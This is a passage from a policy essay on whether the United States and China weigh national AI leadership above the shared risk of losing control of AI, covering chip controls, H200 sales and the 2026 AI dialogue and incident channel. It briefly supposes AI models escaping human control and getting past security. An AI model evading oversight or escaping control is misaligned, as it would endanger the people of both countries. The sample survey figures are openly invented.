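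Most of the questions also concern American rules rather than joint restraint. If the United States slows down alone, a less careful China might build uncontrolled AI instead. A respondent who believes this could choose to stay ahead out of fear of a shared catastrophe, but a pollster would count them as putting leadership before safety.

A better experiment would describe two national AI programmes that would give Americans the same income and health. One would put the United States ahead of China, and the other would put it behind by the same amount. The programme that put the United States ahead would carry an extra risk that humans would lose control of AI and most people in both countries would be killed. Researchers would randomly vary the size of that risk between respondents. They would also tell half the respondents that the leading country could not use its lead to coerce or attack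 the other, and tell the rest that it could. The results might look like this, though these figures are invented.

| Extra risk of catastrophe | Choose to lead when a lead is harmless | Choose to lead when a lead allows coercion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 in 20 | 20% | 50% |

The middle column would show concern about rank by itself, because Americans would be equally rich, healthy and secure whichever country led. Half of them would accept a 1 in 100 risk of catastrophe to be ahead instead of behind. For someone who would accept that risk but no more, being ahead is worth about a hundredth as much as avoiding the catastrophe. In the last column, half would accept a 1 in 20 risk, so most of the willingness to take risks would come from fear of what China could do with its lead. Powell's model implies that better defences could reduce the willingness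 that comes from this fear.

Some respondents would not believe a Chinese lead could be harmless, so researchers would have to ask afterwards what respondents had expected China to do. Replacing China with an unnamed country for some respondents would show how much of the result came from dislike of China. Researchers could also put the same choices to people in China, with the countries reversed, and to current or former officials in both countries.

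## Which fear has guided American and Chinese policy?

Governments rarely explain how they weigh one danger against another, but their actions offer some evidence. A ban on chip exports protects a country's position, while a hotline reduces a danger that both countries share. The most revealing choices are those where a government can't pursue both aims, such as whether to slow down its own AI companies.

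### The American pursuit of a lead

In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a change in the aim of American export controls. Washington had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The old aim allowed the United States to stop worrying once it was far enough ahead, much like the defensive states Grieco described, whereas any further setback for Chinese chipmakers is a gain under the new aim, as it is in Grieco's formula.

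Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024. Officials justified the controls by pointing to military uses such as weapons design, so their stated reason was fear of what China could do with the chips.

The controls might also reduce the shared danger. If Chinese developers stay well behind, American developers have less reason to rush, as Aschenbrenner argues. But American companies also race against one another, and the controls give Beijing a strong reason to build a chip industry that Washington cannot influence. The controls' effect on safety is therefore uncertain, but it is clear from Sullivan's own words that they are meant to preserve a lead.

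The congressional commission can only give advice, so its 2024 call for a Manhattan-style programme shows what some people in Washington wanted rather than a government decision.

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, is better evidence because it set government policy. Most of it concerns removing regulations, building data centres and power plants, and selling American AI to allies. It also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and government testing of the most advanced models for national security risks. These recommendations could make AI safer without reducing the United States' lead. But the plan favoured speed where safety might have required rules that slowed companies down.

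President Trump defended that choice in September 2026 by claiming that stronger regulation could allow China to overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

His administration also kept tightening controls while talking to Beijing. On 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Five days after the meeting, Washington put several South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist.

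The United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. When a reporter asked about it, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, according to Zeng (2026) in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

### Why sell chips to a rival?

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 was not Nvidia's best chip, but it was far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Rendall and colleagues noted that a government determined to stay ahead would be unlikely to approve such a sale.

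Suppose a shipment is worth 1 unit to the United States in revenue and 3 units to China in computing power. Under Grieco's formula, the United States values the sale at 1 − 2k, where k is the weight it gives to its relative position, so it should refuse if k is above 0.5. Approving the sale suggests that its k is lower or that it sees the sale's effects differently.

It might see them differently if it expected China to build its own chips anyway. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese companies that rely on Nvidia will buy less from Chinese chipmakers, leaving those chipmakers with less money to improve. Suppose China could get 2.5 of the 3 units from its own chips. The sale would then add only 0.5 units, and the United States would gain more than China, so approving it would make sense at any k. This is Lieshout's point that a state compares a deal with what it expects to happen without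 one.

The sales may also have simpler motives, since they bring money to Nvidia and the US Treasury, which is an absolute gain. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the policy as a limit on China. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 he said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, because Trump had taken a "very firm line". He also played down differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions that he had voiced earlier. If officials did disagree, the policy may be a compromise that no single American motive explains.

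The H200 sales are therefore a problem for the theory that concern about relative position explains everything. But they don't suggest that fear of uncontrolled AI replaced that concern, because selling chips to a rival doesn't make AI easier to control and may allow one more developer to build dangerous systems.

### Is China trying to overtake the United States?

There is some evidence that China is competing for the lead in AI. In 2017 its government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It is supporting an independent chip industry at great expense, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have said openly that they want to build artificial general intelligence. ABC News reports that Washington describes Chinese attempts to copy the abilities of American models as "aggressive, malicious". Beijing replied that Washington wanted to hold Chinese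 companies back and create a monopoly.

However, a country can want to lead the world in AI without racing to build superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race to superintelligence is largely American. In his view, some American companies and politicians assume that China shares their goal, although there is little evidence that its government is pursuing superintelligence to dominate the world. In the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a specialist on Chinese AI likewise describes the focus on artificial general intelligence as particularly American.

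According to ABC News, American companies are using their greater computing power to develop more advanced models, while China wants people around the world to adopt its cheaper, open models. China's open releases are hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive strategic advantage, because a government that expected the next model to bring world domination would be unlikely to let its companies give away the current one for rivals to learn from.

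China may also be adapting to a shortage of chips. If it cannot match American computing power, spreading AI through the economy and winning foreign users makes sense whatever its long-term goal. Its behaviour today is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with as many chips as the United States has.

Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, although he thought it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, China is accepting slower progress now in return for independence later, which suggests that it expects a long contest. A government that believed it had only a few years to win would probably buy every good chip it could get. That choice also fits Grieco's concern that a stronger partner can cut off supplies. But the explanation comes from a rival official, and the conditions attached to the sales might also have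 put buyers off.

If the American government believes China is racing, it has more reason to race too, and Beijing may then respond. ABC News reports that each country sees the other as the problem. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about the past, the race could still become real.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but announced no agreement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short, and neither government offered the other a way to check that it was complying.

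When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but they did not set up a regular dialogue on AI until September.

According to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. Officials exchanged views on AI during trade talks shortly before that meeting, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security.

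Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House recorded the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted by The Korea Times, the fact sheet announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place by November, and a communication channel for incidents.

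The dialogue's name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems far more capable than humans. He prefers the term because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. According to the White House, both leaders agreed to use it, but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's announcement of the same agreement, refers only to artificial intelligence.

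The two leaders also spoke differently about the danger. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that American officials were discussing guardrails even as Trump publicly rejected them.

The agreement also left out most of the details that would make the channel useful. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

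Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it.

The next day, Bessent described a more specific understanding to CNBC. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in "any military decisions" involving the technology, but moments later he referred only to "major" military actions. The first commitment might cover a drone choosing its target or a program sorting intelligence reports, while the second might cover only the decision to begin an attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding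 would work.

Yang and Wang (2026) report in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* that, at the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and superintelligence. The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. China's official account of the meeting does not mention military AI or guardrails.

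| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Next exchange by November | Next round in November |
| Incident channel, September | Agreed | Agreed |
| Military AI, November | Humans must take part, according to Bessent | No mention |
| Human control of AI in general, November | Bessent spoke only of military uses | Xi's stated aim |

The September agreement is well established because both governments announced it. The evidence for the military understanding is mainly an American official's account. Xi's wish to keep AI under human control is consistent with that understanding, but it is not a promise about weapons.

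### Did the November dialogue take place?

On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning referred the question to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a speech in which Bessent said the United States had "begun that important work" by establishing the dialogue.

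According to EconoTimes, the talks had not yet taken place as of 17 November. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November. Neither Bessent's remarks after the summit nor the official Chinese account mentions a separate session between officials.

It is therefore unclear whether the dialogue took place. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen or in the last days of the month. The Korea Times suggested in September that the "next exchange" might mean the meeting between Trump and Xi. If so, the governments kept their promise, but only in a conversation where AI was one subject among many.

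Chinese negotiators had apparently hoped for more. A source involved in the talks told Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to make progress on specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three areas for progress:

- The countries could agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour by a model amount to a serious loss of control.
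- They could decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report.
- They could place AI in a wider framework that gave China a full part and let more countries be heard.

Neither government has announced an agreement in any of these areas. The last would also be hard for Washington to accept. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as warning in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

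### Do the agreements cost either side anything?

One hypothesis is that the two governments agree only to measures that do not change their relative position. The next table applies this hypothesis to the main steps so far. The effects listed are judgements rather than measurements.

| Step | Did both governments agree to it? | Effect on relative position | Effect on shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
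| American chip controls, from 2022 | No | Protect the American lead | Uncertain |
| Statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Yes | Almost none | Small reduction |
| *Winning the Race*, 2025 | No | Aims to extend the American lead | Mixed |
| H200 sales, from December 2025 | No, an American decision | Probably help China | None, or a small increase |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Yes | Almost none so far | Possible reduction |
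| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Yes, according to Bessent | Almost none unless enforced | Possible reduction |
| Joint slowdown | No | Could change who is ahead | Potentially large reduction |

The three measures that both sides have accepted fit the hypothesis, and so does the lack of a slowdown. Bessent drew the same distinction when he said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" but insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He may have wanted to reassure Americans that Trump had given nothing away, but he could say so only because the understanding required no obvious sacrifice.

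Trade policy shows a similar pattern. The Korea Times reports that in September the two governments agreed on recommendations to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but only on goods that neither considered sensitive. Grieco would have advised equal amounts and harmless products for two rivals that worry about each other's gains.

The military understanding could become a counterexample. If autonomous weapons could react much faster than weapons that wait for a person, a country that kept its promise would be at a disadvantage against one that did not. Neither country gives up much by making the promise now, because it is vague and nobody can check it. Both might lose military speed and secrecy under a precise version with inspections.

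The incident channel could also come to require sensitive disclosures. To warn Beijing that an American model had escaped, Washington might have to reveal what the model could do and how it got past American security. American companies have the most advanced models, so they might have more to disclose. China would face a similar problem if it had to admit that a model had caused damage abroad. The two governments have not settled what to report and when, and those rules would determine how much each has to reveal. Their leaving these rules open supports the hypothesis, though two months is not long to negotiate them.

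The H200 sales contradict a broader claim that neither government ever gives up an advantage. They are consistent with the narrower hypothesis because they were not part of an agreement to reduce a shared danger. But they show that Washington will accept some loss of position for money or influence, which makes it harder to argue that concern about position alone stops it from slowing down.

China's domestic rules are another possible counterexample. Since 2023 China has required companies to complete security assessments and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. These requirements may slow Chinese developers in their competition with American ones. But they largely serve to keep political control over what the systems produce, so they are weak evidence of a fear of superintelligence.

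Agreements that require little sacrifice also reveal little about how the two fears compare. Suppose a hotline makes both countries 1 unit safer and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Under Grieco's formula, it is worth 1 to each country whatever the value of k, so a government that cared greatly about its relative position and one that ignored it would both sign. A government with no fear of AI might also sign for the sake of good relations.

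The order of events may also have an innocent explanation, since rivals often begin with easier steps. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit missiles, and the American-Chinese dialogue is only a few months old. Before the Washington summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be almost impossible, but that Trump and Xi needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI was dangerous to both countries.

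### Other reasons for not slowing down

Suppose a joint pause would make each country 5 units safer but transfer 2 units of advantage from the United States to China. The United States would gain 3 units overall and China 7, so Washington would value the pause at 3 − 4k and refuse only if k were above 0.75. If American officials instead thought the pause would make each country only 1 unit safer, with the same transfer, they would expect the United States to lose 1 unit overall and would refuse even if k were 0. An observer who saw only the refusal could not tell whether it came from concern about relative position or from doubt about the danger.

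There is some evidence of doubt in Washington about the danger of AI escaping human control. Trump has publicly resisted new curbs, and when Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models in November, he meant their use in cyberattacks, not a loss of control. Xi has spoken more clearly about keeping AI under human control, and the agenda that Yuyuan Tantian described included reporting cases of models escaping. But public statements are a poor guide to beliefs. China is behind in the most advanced models and would often gain from a pause, so its government might stress the danger even if it only half believed in it.

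Company lobbying may explain part of the record. Nvidia earns money from sales to China, and ABC News reports that Trump consulted Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time. AI developers benefit when officials believe that regulation would let China win. Yet companies have not always got what they wanted, since Nvidia lost a large market because of the chip controls. Companies also want different things. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their models in China and want the United States to protect its lead, but have also called for cooperation with China on safety.

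Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to combine these aims in an essay published in September 2026. He called for slower AI development, which he said would eventually require Chinese cooperation. He also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called his ideas a "Cold War playbook".

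Beijing had good reason to object to a mutual pause that left the restrictions on China's chips in place. Such a pause might make the American lead permanent, as the Soviet Union had feared the Baruch Plan would. But if Washington dropped the restrictions first, it would give up an advantage before it knew whether China would slow down. Each government could therefore want a pause and still reject the version its rival preferred. This is a concern about relative position, although it could come from fear of being coerced later rather than a wish to be first.

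American domestic politics adds an obstacle that has little to do with China. Kratsios said the United States would reject any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control" over the technology. An administration that distrusts international institutions might oppose a strong AI treaty even if every other party were a close ally. But the same administration has also resisted domestic regulation that would not involve foreign inspectors, so concern about sovereignty cannot explain all of its policy.

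Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Equal safety requirements would slow developers in both countries, though not necessarily by the same amount. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Whether they agree to a duty to test systems before release, or to report serious incidents within a fixed time, would reveal more about their priorities than another statement about human control.
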